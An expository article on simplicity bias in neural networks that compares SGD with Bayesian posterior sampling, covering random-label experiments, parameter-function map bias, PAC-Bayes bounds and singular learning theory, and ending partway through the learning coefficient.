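# Simplicity bias in Bayesian learning and in stochastic gradient descent

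## Two ways of choosing among networks that fit the data

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning method to choose simple functions among those that fit its training data. The term comes up mostly in attempts to explain why neural networks work. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the loss, a measure of error on known examples, is small. The goal is generalisation, which means giving right answers on examples not used in training. Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have enough weights to fit their training data in many different ways. Most of those ways predict badly on new data, yet trained networks usually predict well.

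Researchers have two broad explanations for simplicity bias. One is that the architecture, the layout of layers and connections, already makes simple functions common, so a network drawn at random from those that fit the data would do about as well as a trained one. The other is that the training algorithm tends to find simple functions that a random draw would mostly miss. Each explanation corresponds to a way of choosing a network, by random draw or by training, and much of the research compares the networks chosen in these two ways.

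### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the puzzle its modern form in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a frog might be labeled a truck. Nothing in the images predicts these labels, so a network can fit them only by memorizing them. They then trained standard image networks on this data without changing any settings.

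A small version of Inception, an image network with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, and 85.75% on test images. The 85.75% comes from a run with no explicit regulariser, meaning no added device, such as a penalty on large weights, to discourage complicated solutions. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without retuning.

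This experiment poses a problem for the classical account of generalisation, which calls a class of functions simple if it lacks the flexibility to fit arbitrary labels. Given enough data, training error and true error are close for every function in a simple class at once, so it doesn't matter which one the algorithm returns. Networks that can memorise random labels have no such guarantee. We can't recover the guarantee by assuming that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of what the architecture can express. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that if the reachable part were simple in the classical sense, training error on random labels would have stayed high, whereas it fell to almost nothing.

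A network can also fit the true labels perfectly and generalize badly. One way to produce such a network is to add the test images to the training set with random labels and train until it fits everything. The network then classifies every genuine training example correctly but fails on the test set. Zhang and colleagues mention this method for linear models, and their experiment implies that it also works for networks. A network with 86% test accuracy and one with 10% can both fit the training data perfectly, so perfect fit cannot explain the difference between them.

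Their results also show that architecture matters a great deal to test accuracy. With true labels and no regularisers, Inception scored 85.75% on test images, a version of the older network AlexNet 76.07%, and a plain network with three fully connected hidden layers 52.39%. All of them fitted the training set perfectly, and all had between 1.4 and 1.7 million weights. These differences don't settle the dispute, because changing the architecture alters both the fitting functions available and the path that training takes among them.

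### Descent and random draws

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard training method. It starts from random weights, works out the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples, moves the weights a short way downhill, and repeats:

new w = w − η × (gradient of the batch loss at w)

Here w stands for all the weights and η for the step size. Theorists often study gradient flow, an idealisation with infinitely small steps and no batch noise. When many weight settings reach zero loss, the procedure still ends at one of them. Its implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others, even though no term in the loss favours them. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys attempts to characterise this bias.

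The Bayesian rule starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights fixed before any data arrive, and involves no gradient descent. The prior is usually a bell curve centred on zero. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function it determines. Many settings can give the same function, so some functions turn up far more often than others when the weights are random. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) write P(f) for the prior over functions, which is the probability that random weights compute the function f.

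The likelihood measures how well a function accounts for the data. Their version is fit-or-fail: it equals 1 if f gives the right label for every example in the training set S, and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule combines likelihood and prior into the posterior:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S)

P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the data. When the likelihood is 1 for functions that fit and 0 for the rest, Bayes' rule rules out the functions that don't fit and divides the prior probability of each remaining function by P(S). If two functions both fit, and random weights produce one of them a thousand times as often as the other, its posterior probability is also a thousand times as high. Any preference among fitting functions therefore comes from the prior, which depends on the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

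In principle, one can sample a function from the Bayesian posterior by drawing random weights repeatedly until the network fits the training set. Mingard and colleagues compare the posterior with a second distribution, the probability that SGD, started from random weights, ends at a given function f. If the two distributions broadly agree, the architecture accounts for the choice of function. If they differ greatly, SGD also has an important influence on that choice.

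A posterior draw is a single network, while the posterior average combines the predictions of every weight setting, each weighted by its posterior probability. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) note in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* that this average is the best available predictor when the model's assumptions are correct. This guarantee does not apply to a single draw. So if an SGD-trained network performs worse than a posterior average, the cause may be the averaging rather than a worse choice of function. The fair comparisons are one trained network against one draw, or the pooled predictions of many separately trained networks against the posterior average.

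### A worked example with two weights

Take a model with two inputs and two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The training set holds one example, the input (1, 2) with target 5. A weight setting fits exactly when

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

The solutions form a line, which includes (1, 2), (3, 1), (5, 0) and (−1, 3). On the new input (1, 0) these four predict 1, 3, 5 and −1. The data alone give no reason to choose among them.

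The gradient of the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2), so every step of gradient descent runs along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), halving the remaining distance each time, and converge to (1, 2). This is the point on the line nearest to the origin, so it is the solution with the least norm, or length of the weight vector. Its norm is about 2.24, against 5 for the solution (5, 0). Gradient descent finds this solution even though the loss has no term for length. Zhang and colleagues give the general argument for linear models. Each SGD step adds a multiple of some training input, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of training inputs, and only one fitting solution has that form. Vardi notes that from any other start, gradient flow ends at the fitting solution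 nearest to its starting point.

For the Bayesian rule, let each weight have an independent standard Gaussian prior (mean 0, variance 1). Split a random weight vector into a part along (1, 2) and a part along the perpendicular direction (2, −1), which is the direction of the solution line. A standard Gaussian looks the same from every angle, so the two parts are independent. The data point fixes the part along (1, 2) and carries no information about the other. A posterior draw is therefore

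(1, 2) + z × (2, −1)/√5, with z a standard Gaussian random number.

One posterior draw might be (1.8, 1.6) and another (0.2, 2.4). Finding such draws by guess and check would be slow even in this tiny model, because only about one prior draw in 3,400 gives an output within 0.01 of the target. The average of all posterior draws is (1, 2), which is exactly where gradient descent from zero ends up. A single posterior draw would almost never land there.

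Gradient descent on the same loss returns a posterior draw, rather than the posterior average, if it starts from a prior draw. From the prior draw (1, 0), for example, descent again moves only along (1, 2) and stops at (1.8, 1.6). The part of the starting point that lay along the solution line doesn't change. Since the starting point came from the prior, that part is a Gaussian random number with the spread that the posterior requires, so the end point is an exact posterior draw. Statisticians use this as a practical sampling method called "sample-then-optimise". The thesis *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) writes the result as a prior draw plus a correction for its misfit to the data.

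The posterior average and the gradient descent result match exactly only if the prior's spread fits the way descent moves the weights. If the prior variance of w₁ is raised to 4 and that of w₂ stays at 1, the posterior average moves to (2.5, 1.25), because large values of w₁ are now more probable under the prior. Gradient descent still reaches (1, 2) from zero, and its end points still average (1, 2) when it starts from draws of the new prior.

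It also needs a model that is linear in its weights. If the sum is replaced by a product, a weight setting fits when w₁ × w₂ = 1. The solutions then lie on a curve, and the downhill direction changes as the weights move. Gradient descent doesn't move from (0, 0), because the slope there is zero. From other starting points, gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, an instance of a conservation law that Vardi describes for layered networks. If the starting points are drawn from the standard Gaussian prior, this quantity has variance 4 both before and after training, compared with about 5.7 under the posterior. Descent therefore ends at solutions whose two weights are somewhat closer in size than under the posterior. Every solution of this small model computes the same function, so the difference doesn't affect predictions, but in a larger network a shift of this kind can change which function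 training produces.

Making a network very wide does not by itself restore the exact match, even though in the limit of infinite width, with suitable scaling, a network trained by gradient flow behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. He and colleagues explain why for squared-error loss. One kernel, a function of pairs of inputs, describes how the outputs at two inputs vary together across random starting weights; another describes how a training step on one input changes the output at the other. Training from a random start gives posterior draws only if the two kernels are proportional, and in a wide network with every layer trained they are not. This is the unequal-variance problem from the two-weight model on a larger scale. Training only the last layer makes the kernels agree and gives exact posterior draws, but it leaves all earlier layers random. He and colleagues instead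 train every layer and add to each network a fixed random function that supplies the missing variation.

So for ordinary networks of finite width, no theorem guarantees that the two rules agree, and the difference between them has to be measured experimentally.

### What "simple" means

Both camps say that their rule picks simple solutions, but the word covers at least six properties:

- Short description: a short program or code reproduces the function. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest such program.
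- Low norm: the weights are small, usually as measured by the sum of their squares.
- Low rank: the rows of a weight matrix are all combinations of a few basic rows.
- Large margin: the training points lie far from the boundary that the classifier draws between classes.
- Flatness: the loss rises only gently as the weights move away from the solution.
- Low learning coefficient: weight settings almost as good as the best fill a comparatively large volume, in a sense that singular learning theory makes exact.

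These measures can disagree. For example, a two-by-two matrix might have 1 and 3 in the top row, 3 at the lower left, and the last entry missing. Filling in 0 gives the smallest norm, while filling in 9 gives the smallest rank, because the second row is then three times the first. Two norms can also disagree. In the two-weight example, the solution with the smallest sum of squares is (1, 2), while the one with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 2.5).

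A further difficulty with flatness, as Vardi points out, is that the same function can have both sharp and flat representations. In the product model, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² the largest curvature is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. In a linear model, flatness can't distinguish between solutions, because the curvature is the same at all of them.

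Description length seems the most natural meaning of simplicity, but it depends on the language of description. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that changing the encoding can make a short hypothesis long and a long one short. Counting parameters doesn't solve the problem, because the family of curves sin(αx) has a single parameter, α, but unlimited classical capacity.

### Preference, performance and explanation

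There are three separate questions about the two rules: which has the stronger preference for simple solutions, which gives better predictions on new data, and whether the preference is the reason for the good predictions. Evidence on either of the first two does not settle the third. In the two-weight example, gradient descent from zero has the strongest possible preference for simple solutions, since it always returns the one of least norm. But if the true relation is (5, 0), so that only the first input matters, this solution predicts 1 on the input (1, 0), where the right answer is 5.

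Zhang and colleagues found something similar in real data. When they fitted a linear-type model exactly to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the least-norm solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they passed the images through a standard filter, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%. A norm by itself therefore doesn't measure how well a model will predict. Small norm may still go with good prediction within a single representation of the images, since this comparison is between two representations, and they report that deliberately bad solutions had much larger norms.

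Sterkenburg and colleagues make this a general objection. In their reading, people who give explanations of this type identify a bias in the learning method, interpret it as a bias towards simplicity, and then assume that it helps. Classical theory had a theorem to support that last step, but it concerns the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and they know of no comparable result for individual functions. Error bounds do exist for individual compressible networks, but they are useful only when the functions that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen prior. That these functions are compressible is an assumption about the world, perhaps a good one, but calling the bias Occam's razor (the maxim that one should prefer the simpler explanation) gives no evidence for it.

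The learning coefficient comes closest to filling the gap, since a theorem ties it to expected error for Bayesian prediction. However, that theorem is about the posterior average and assumes that the model can represent the truth exactly. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it a central open question whether the same geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

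## The view that the architecture already favours simple functions

Training methods that update the weights in very different ways produce networks that predict about equally well. Gradient descent without batch noise usually comes within a few percentage points of SGD on test data, and networks trained without any gradients can also do well. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed a common cause in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They argued that random weights produce simple functions so much more often than complicated ones that almost any method of fitting the data will end at a simple one.

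Valle Pérez and colleagues focus on the prior over functions P(f), the probability that a network with random weights computes f. "Simple" here describes the function, not the number of weights. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one able to fit the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect P(f) to change little as a network grows, once the network can express nearly every function.

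### Why a common function has to be simple

The theoretical part of the case comes from algorithmic information theory, the study of Kolmogorov complexity. Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived a bound for any process that turns random inputs into outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to the parameter-function map, with the weights as the input and the whole function as the output:

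P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

K(f) is a computable estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f, so the upper bound on a function's probability falls exponentially as its description gets longer.

The bound rests on a standard idea about codes. If a process produces outputs with known probabilities, an efficient code can give each output a label of about log₂(1/P) bits, so that common outputs get short labels. An output with probability 1/1,024 gets a label of 10 bits. Anyone who has a description of the process can reconstruct the code and use the label to find the output. So if the process takes 50 bits to describe, this output has a description of roughly 60 bits. By the same reasoning, a function whose shortest description is 100 bits cannot have a probability much above 2^−50 under that process.

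The argument works only when the process is much simpler than its typical outputs. Neural networks meet this condition because the length of the recipe "put these numbers into these layers and evaluate the result on every possible input" grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs n, while a typical function of n binary inputs takes 2^n bits to write down. The map must also be nonlinear, have many possible outputs and send many weight settings to the same function. It must not mainly generate pseudorandom outputs, which look complex to a compression program even though a short program produces them. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this last condition the least understood.

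However, the bound only sets an upper limit on each function's probability. It rules out functions that are both complex and common, but a map that gave every function the same tiny probability would also satisfy it. Whether real networks have a strong bias must therefore be tested empirically, and the theory predicts only the direction of any bias.

### Counting functions in a small network

To measure the bias, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network small enough for the same functions to recur. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each, and one binary output. ReLUs are units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible settings, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions. The network can express almost all of them.

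They drew up to 10^10 random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, although if all functions were equally probable, the chance of even one repeat in that many draws would be below one in 10^18. The function ranked r by frequency had a probability close to 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128, so the formula has no adjustable constant. Under this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of draws.

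The paper's estimate that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude comes from extrapolating this formula to all 2^128 functions. The draws can reach only about ten orders of magnitude, though that is already an enormous bias.

They measured complexity with a compression-based Lempel-Ziv measure. It cuts the 128-character string into "words", starting a new word at each stretch that has not occurred before, so a repetitive string needs few words. All the high-probability functions had low complexity on this measure. The pattern also held when they measured complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula or by how often the output changes when one input flips. Replacing Gaussian weights with uniform ones, or changing their variance, barely altered the probabilities.

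They then looked for the same bias in a larger network, a four-layer convolutional one, which applies the same small filters across an image. They drew 250 weight settings and recorded how each labelled 1,000 CIFAR10 images. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label. Labellings with a low ratio again had much higher estimated probabilities.

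When they trained the small network on more complex target functions, test error rose. On truly random targets the network did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. One would expect this from a learner that prefers simple functions, since a preference that lowers error on simple targets must raise it on others.

### From a biased prior to good predictions

A bias towards simple functions helps only if simple functions fit the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues linked this bias to generalisation using PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of predictors drawn at random from a distribution.

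Consider all functions that are wrong on at least 20% of inputs. Any one of them fits 10,000 randomly chosen training examples with probability at most 0.8^10,000, or about e^−2,231. On average, then, all these functions together contribute at most e^−2,231 to P(S), the total prior probability of functions that fit the training set S. If P(S) is much larger than that, nearly all of it must come from functions with a lower error. The exact statement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

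−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

where ε is the expected error of one posterior draw. If every labelling were equally probable, P(S) would be 2^−10,000 for 10,000 two-class examples, and the bound would come out at almost exactly 50%, the error of a coin toss.

They computed the bound for two-class versions of three image datasets, with the first five classes against the last five. For a convolutional network the results were:

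| Dataset | Test error after training | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 32.0% | 48.5% |

The bounds are loose, but they rank the datasets correctly and rise with the true error as more training labels are randomised. The MNIST bound corresponds to a P(S) of roughly e^−1,400, which is vastly larger than the about e^−6,900 that an unbiased prior would give the same labels.

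The theorem applies to posterior draws, whereas the errors in the table come from networks trained by SGD. To connect the two, the paper assumes that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". Its test of this assumption was modest. Plain SGD did not reach zero training error on the Boolean task, so the test used Adam, a popular variant of SGD, and a version of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. Both agreed closely with the estimated posterior when the prior's weight scale was 10, but much less well when it was 1.

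### A million training runs

Mingard and colleagues tested the assumption on a much larger scale in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. For each function f, they estimated P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD finds f when trained on the dataset S, and P_B(f|S), the Bayesian posterior probability of f given S.

To make functions countable, they defined a function by its labels on a fixed set of 100 test images. Two networks that label all 100 images alike count as the same function, even if they differ on other images. In the main experiment, the images were MNIST digits and the task was to tell odd digits from even. There are 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) ways to label the test images, all compatible with a perfect fit to the training set.

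Estimating P_SGD(f|S) was simple but took a lot of computation. They took a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, gave it random starting weights, and trained it on 10,000 images until it first classified all of them correctly. Then they recorded the labels it gave to 100 test images. They repeated this a million times and used the fraction of runs that ended with a given labelling as the estimate.

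Mingard and colleagues had to approximate the posterior, because random weights would practically never fit 10,000 images. As the hidden layers of a random network grow infinitely wide, its outputs approach a Gaussian process. The outputs on any finite set of inputs then follow a joint bell curve, with correlations given by a kernel computed from the architecture. Conditioning a Gaussian process on training data takes only linear algebra. They treated the two classes as target values of −1 and +1, allowed a small error around each target, and drew the outputs on the 100 test images from the resulting posterior. The signs of the outputs gave the labels. They took a million such draws as well.

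The two samples were very similar. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. In both cases, a few tens of functions held 90% of the probability, and the two estimates of their probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average probability over all 2^100 labellings is about 10^−30.

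The small difference in average error does not show that the posterior predicts better. On another test set, of 50 images, SGD had an error of 2.64% and the Gaussian process 3.22%.

The 913 shared functions are also less impressive because they largely reflect agreement on which few test images are hard and how often each method gets them wrong. Two quite different classifiers might agree on that to some extent. Some images are far harder than others, and Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images are nearly independent, so multiplying the probabilities for the individual images predicts the probability of a whole labelling quite accurately.

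Still, similar accuracy alone does not produce this much overlap. Mingard and colleagues also sampled functions from the neural tangent kernel, an idealised model of gradient descent in an infinitely wide network. The sampled functions had an average error of 1.69%, between those of SGD and the Bayesian approximation, but they accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD probability. In this experiment, the Bayesian approximation was closer to real SGD than the idealised model of gradient descent was.

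### Beyond the main experiment

Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a network that classifies film reviews, and a small set of radar measurements. Changes of architecture also affected both training and the posterior. For example, adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, made the best function on Fashion-MNIST more probable under both.

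Many of these experiments used cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, for which the Gaussian-process posterior has no exact formula. The approximation used instead tends to underestimate probabilities, so all its values were multiplied by a constant before the comparison. The constant was 3.59 for MNIST but about 115,000 for the film reviews. Those plots can therefore support claims only about relative probabilities, and the MNIST comparison with squared error remains the strongest evidence.

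In one check without Gaussian processes, they drew 10^10 random weight settings for the seven-input Boolean network and kept those that fitted 32 training inputs, which gave exact posterior samples from a finite network. The SGD probabilities were similar in size to the posterior probabilities for all the target functions they tried. With cross-entropy loss, SGD was about twice as likely as posterior sampling to produce the most probable function. A factor of two is tiny compared with the full range of probabilities, but it can noticeably change the average error when one function dominates.

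Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic argument for why stochastic gradient descent should resemble random sampling. If one function occupies a region of weight space many orders of magnitude larger than another's, a random starting point is far more likely to lie where descent leads to the larger region. They compare this with the evolution of RNA molecules, where the shapes that random sequences produce most often are also the ones evolution tends to find first. The argument depends on very large differences in volume, because the details of the search can matter more when the differences are small.

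Their experiment with wrong labels fits this reasoning. They randomised 20% of the MNIST training labels, which weakens the posterior's preference for a few functions, and SGD's agreement with the posterior largely disappeared. SGD had an average error of 13.4%, against 5.80% for the Gaussian process. The functions found by both methods held 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the SGD probability. SGD still found the functions that the posterior favours, but most of its runs ended at others. So the claim that SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler holds for clean, easy data but not for data with moderate noise.

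### Differences between optimisers

The posterior does not depend on the optimiser, so any difference between optimisers on the same task must come from training. Mingard and colleagues measured several such differences on MNIST with cross-entropy loss. The optimisers below are all variants of SGD that adjust the step size separately for each weight.

| Optimiser | Batch size | Average test error |
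|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, steps four times as large | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

RMSprop made fewer than half as many errors as Adagrad. Their distributions over functions also differed. At batch size 128, Adam resembled Adagrad, and RMSprop resembled Adadelta. Adam at batch size 32 was very close to RMSprop at 128. The effect of batch size also depended on the loss, since with squared error, larger batches gave lower test error.

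Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects. They distinguish why overparameterised networks generalise at all from how to make a working network better. A labelling chosen at random from all those compatible with the training set would get about 50 of the 100 test images wrong. With every optimiser in the table, the trained network gets between one and three wrong. On this account, the architecture explains the drop from 50 errors to about two, and the choice of optimiser explains the small differences that remain.

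That division is reasonable for the puzzle posed by random labels, but it makes the optimiser look unimportant partly because the comparison starts from random guessing. For someone choosing between two working systems, halving the error is a large effect, and the posterior does not explain it. These figures also come from a single set of 100 images, where one difficult image can move the average by a sizeable fraction of a percentage point, so the ranking of optimisers may not hold on other data.

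### Turning the bias down

One way to test whether the simplicity bias causes good generalisation is to weaken the bias and see whether generalisation suffers. ReLU networks are unsuitable for this because, if the network has no constant offsets, multiplying all its weights by the same positive number rescales the output but doesn't change its sign, so the classification stays the same.

Networks with tanh units behave differently. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that flattens at −1 and +1. With large weights, most units sit near one of these extremes, and small differences between inputs can grow from layer to layer until similar inputs give unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. Mingard and colleagues had already noted a 2019 result by Greg Yang and Hadi Salman that the simplicity bias fades in deep networks in this regime.

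In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (preprint 2023, journal version 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues built tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units for the seven-input Boolean task and varied the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the training error was zero, then tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each target.

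On simple targets, the networks with weight scale 8 did significantly worse than those with weight scale 1. They usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the networks with weight scale 1 usually learned simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose uniformly among the functions that fit the data did no better than chance on any target.

Even with the weaker bias at weight scale 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so ten more bits of complexity bring about 1,000 times as many functions. If each of those is 1,000 times less probable, the simple and complex groups are equally probable. If each is only 100 times less probable, the group's total probability grows tenfold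 with every ten bits, so functions with 100 more bits of complexity are together ten billion times as probable as the simple ones.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured this with P(K), the total prior probability of all functions with complexity K. At weight scale 1, P(K) was nearly flat, which means the bias towards simple functions almost exactly cancelled the growth in the number of functions as K increases. At weight scale 8, most of the probability lay on complex functions. So a prior can strongly favour each simple function over each complex one and still generalise badly.

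They also set an upper limit on complexity by discarding every learned function above it. For the uniform learner, test error grew steadily as they raised the limit past the target's complexity. For the network with weight scale 1, the error hardly changed, because the network rarely learned more complex functions even when the limit allowed them.

An obvious objection is that the weight scale sets the starting point of training as well as the prior. Larger starting weights change the path that gradient descent takes, so worse generalisation at weight scale 8 might come from the training and not from the prior. Mingard, Rees and colleagues have a partial answer, a prediction that contains nothing about gradient descent:

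P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

Here ε(K) is the error of the best few functions of complexity K, and m is the number of training examples. The second factor is the chance that such functions fit the training set. Multiplying it by the measured prior predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions well, at both weight scales and for several targets and training-set sizes. In this small system, the change in the prior is enough to explain the main change in the outcome. But the prediction only covers groups of functions of equal complexity, so training could still affect which functions are learned within each group.

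The image experiments support the same conclusion but cannot separate the two causes. In tanh networks, test error on MNIST and CIFAR10 rose with either the weight scale or the number of layers, and random networks with larger weights produced more complex labellings. Corrupting 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels shrank the advantage of the more strongly biased networks. Computing the likelihood factor was infeasible for image tasks of this size, so the prediction could not be repeated there.

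These results narrow the original claim, because the bias depends on the activation function and the weight distribution as well as the architecture. Attributing it to the architecture alone is a good approximation for ReLU networks at ordinary weight scales, but a worse one for deep tanh networks.

The choice of prior can affect the results even for ReLU networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the variance of the weights after SGD training and found it about ten times smaller than they had assumed. When they used the measured variance in their error bounds, the bounds rose above 50% and became useless. They noted that the variance of trained weights need not equal that of the best-matching prior, but also that SGD might be finding better solutions than near-uniform sampling would.

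### The missing features

The most serious objection to the large-scale comparison is that a Gaussian process leaves out how a network's features adapt to the task during training. Features are the intermediate quantities that the hidden layers compute, and they change as training changes the hidden weights. In an image classifier, features in early layers might respond to edges and those in later layers to wheels or ears.

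In the infinite-width Gaussian process, the architecture and the weight distribution fix the kernel before any data arrive, and the kernel determines which inputs count as similar. Data change the predicted outputs but not this measure of similarity. The approximation therefore excludes feature learning, which is one of the main things a trained network might do better than a random draw.

We would expect a close match on MNIST if the fixed kernel already suits the task. Telling odd digits from even ones is easy enough that both methods get about 98% right without new features. The match is therefore not evidence about tasks where good features have to be learned. CIFAR10 would be a harder test, but these papers use it for error bounds and tanh experiments, not to compare SGD with the posterior function by function.

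Valle Pérez and colleagues checked the approximation directly by drawing random weights for a finite network with two hidden layers of 784 units each. Labellings of ten MNIST images had nearly the same probabilities under this network as under the Gaussian process. This supports the approximation for the prior on a few images. Conditioning on 10,000 images is a much stricter test, because it involves labellings with probabilities like e^−1,400, for which a small departure from a Gaussian process could matter a great deal. The exact Boolean check avoids this problem, but only for a tiny network and 32 training examples.

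The tests also have only two classes and at most 100 test inputs, and Mingard and colleagues explain that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed. A million runs can measure only the functions that training finds fairly often. They conjecture that SGD also finds the vast number of bad functions only in proportion to their posterior probability. This uncertainty hardly matters for average error on clean MNIST, where only 2.3% of SGD runs found functions missing from the Gaussian-process sample, but that share was three quarters with 20% random labels.

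Mingard, Rees and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their methods are unlikely to explain how feature learning improves generalisation, and that their results do not rule out SGD adding useful biases of its own. They claim that the prior solves the basic problem of overfitting, and that other effects can improve generalisation further.

The objection does not refute the architecture view either. In the posterior of a finite-width network, the hidden weights do depend on the data, so a random draw can have features suited to the task. If a trained network outperforms its Gaussian process, the advantage may come from finite width rather than gradient descent. Separating the two effects requires sampling from the posterior of finite networks, either by guess and check or by methods that sample the weights of Bayesian networks directly.

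## Singular learning theory: why a Bayesian learner favours degenerate solutions

Singular learning theory describes how the posterior over a network's weights behaves as the training set grows and, unlike the Gaussian-process comparisons, it works with networks of finite width. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions, and his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* contains its main theorems. These theorems imply that the posterior favours degenerate solutions, whose weights can move in some directions with little or no change in the loss.

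### Why classical statistics fails for networks

Classical statistics treats the loss around the best parameters as a bowl with a single lowest point. As data accumulate, the posterior shrinks to a narrow bell curve at the bottom of the bowl. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives the two conditions a model must meet for this to hold. Different parameter settings must give different predictions, and the Fisher information matrix must be positive definite. This matrix measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the parameters move slightly, and it is positive definite if a small move in any direction changes them. Models that meet both conditions are called regular, and all others are called singular.

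Neural networks are singular. The product model, with output w₁w₂x, already fails both conditions. Many of its weight settings give the same function, and with Gaussian noise of variance 1 the Fisher matrix is the average of x² times

[ w₂²  w₁w₂ ]
[ w₁w₂  w₁² ]

Its determinant is w₁²w₂² − (w₁w₂)², which is zero for every choice of weights. The matrix therefore has rank one almost everywhere instead of two, and rank zero at (0, 0). In ReLU networks, multiplying the weights into a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten also leaves the function unchanged. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the function. Murfet and colleagues report that in feedforward ReLU networks the matrix loses rank at every nontrivial weight setting.

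This failure affects how models are compared. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for comparing them, adds a penalty of (d/2) log n to a model's total training loss, where d is the number of parameters, n the number of examples and log the natural logarithm. For the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues, with 1.65 million weights and 50,000 images, the penalty is about 8.9 million. Guessing evenly among the ten classes gives a total loss of 50,000 × log 10, or about 115,000, so it scores better than a network that fits every image. Murfet and colleagues call this argument a serious mathematical error, because the derivation of the BIC assumes a bowl-shaped loss around the minimum.

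They also tested the bell-curve approximation on small networks with three inputs. After training, they froze the early layers and computed the posterior over the weights in the last layers, of which there were at most 18. The bell-curve approximation gave average test errors at least ten times as large as those of the other methods, including direct sampling.

### The learning coefficient

Watanabe replaced d/2 with a quantity that depends on the shape of the set of good weights. Let K(w) be the excess loss at w, meaning how far its expected loss on new data lies above the minimum. Let V(ε) be the prior probability that random weights have an excess loss below ε. As ε shrinks,

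V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The whole number m, called the multiplicity, is usually less important, and c is a constant. When λ is small, the volume of good weights shrinks slowly as the standard for "good" gets stricter.

If a model has a single weight w and its excess loss is w², the good weights at ε = 10⁻⁸ lie between −10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴, an interval of width 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the excess loss is w⁴ instead, they lie between −10⁻² and 10⁻², an interval 100 times as wide. Dividing ε by 100 shrinks the first interval tenfold but the second only about threefold. The learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, respectively.

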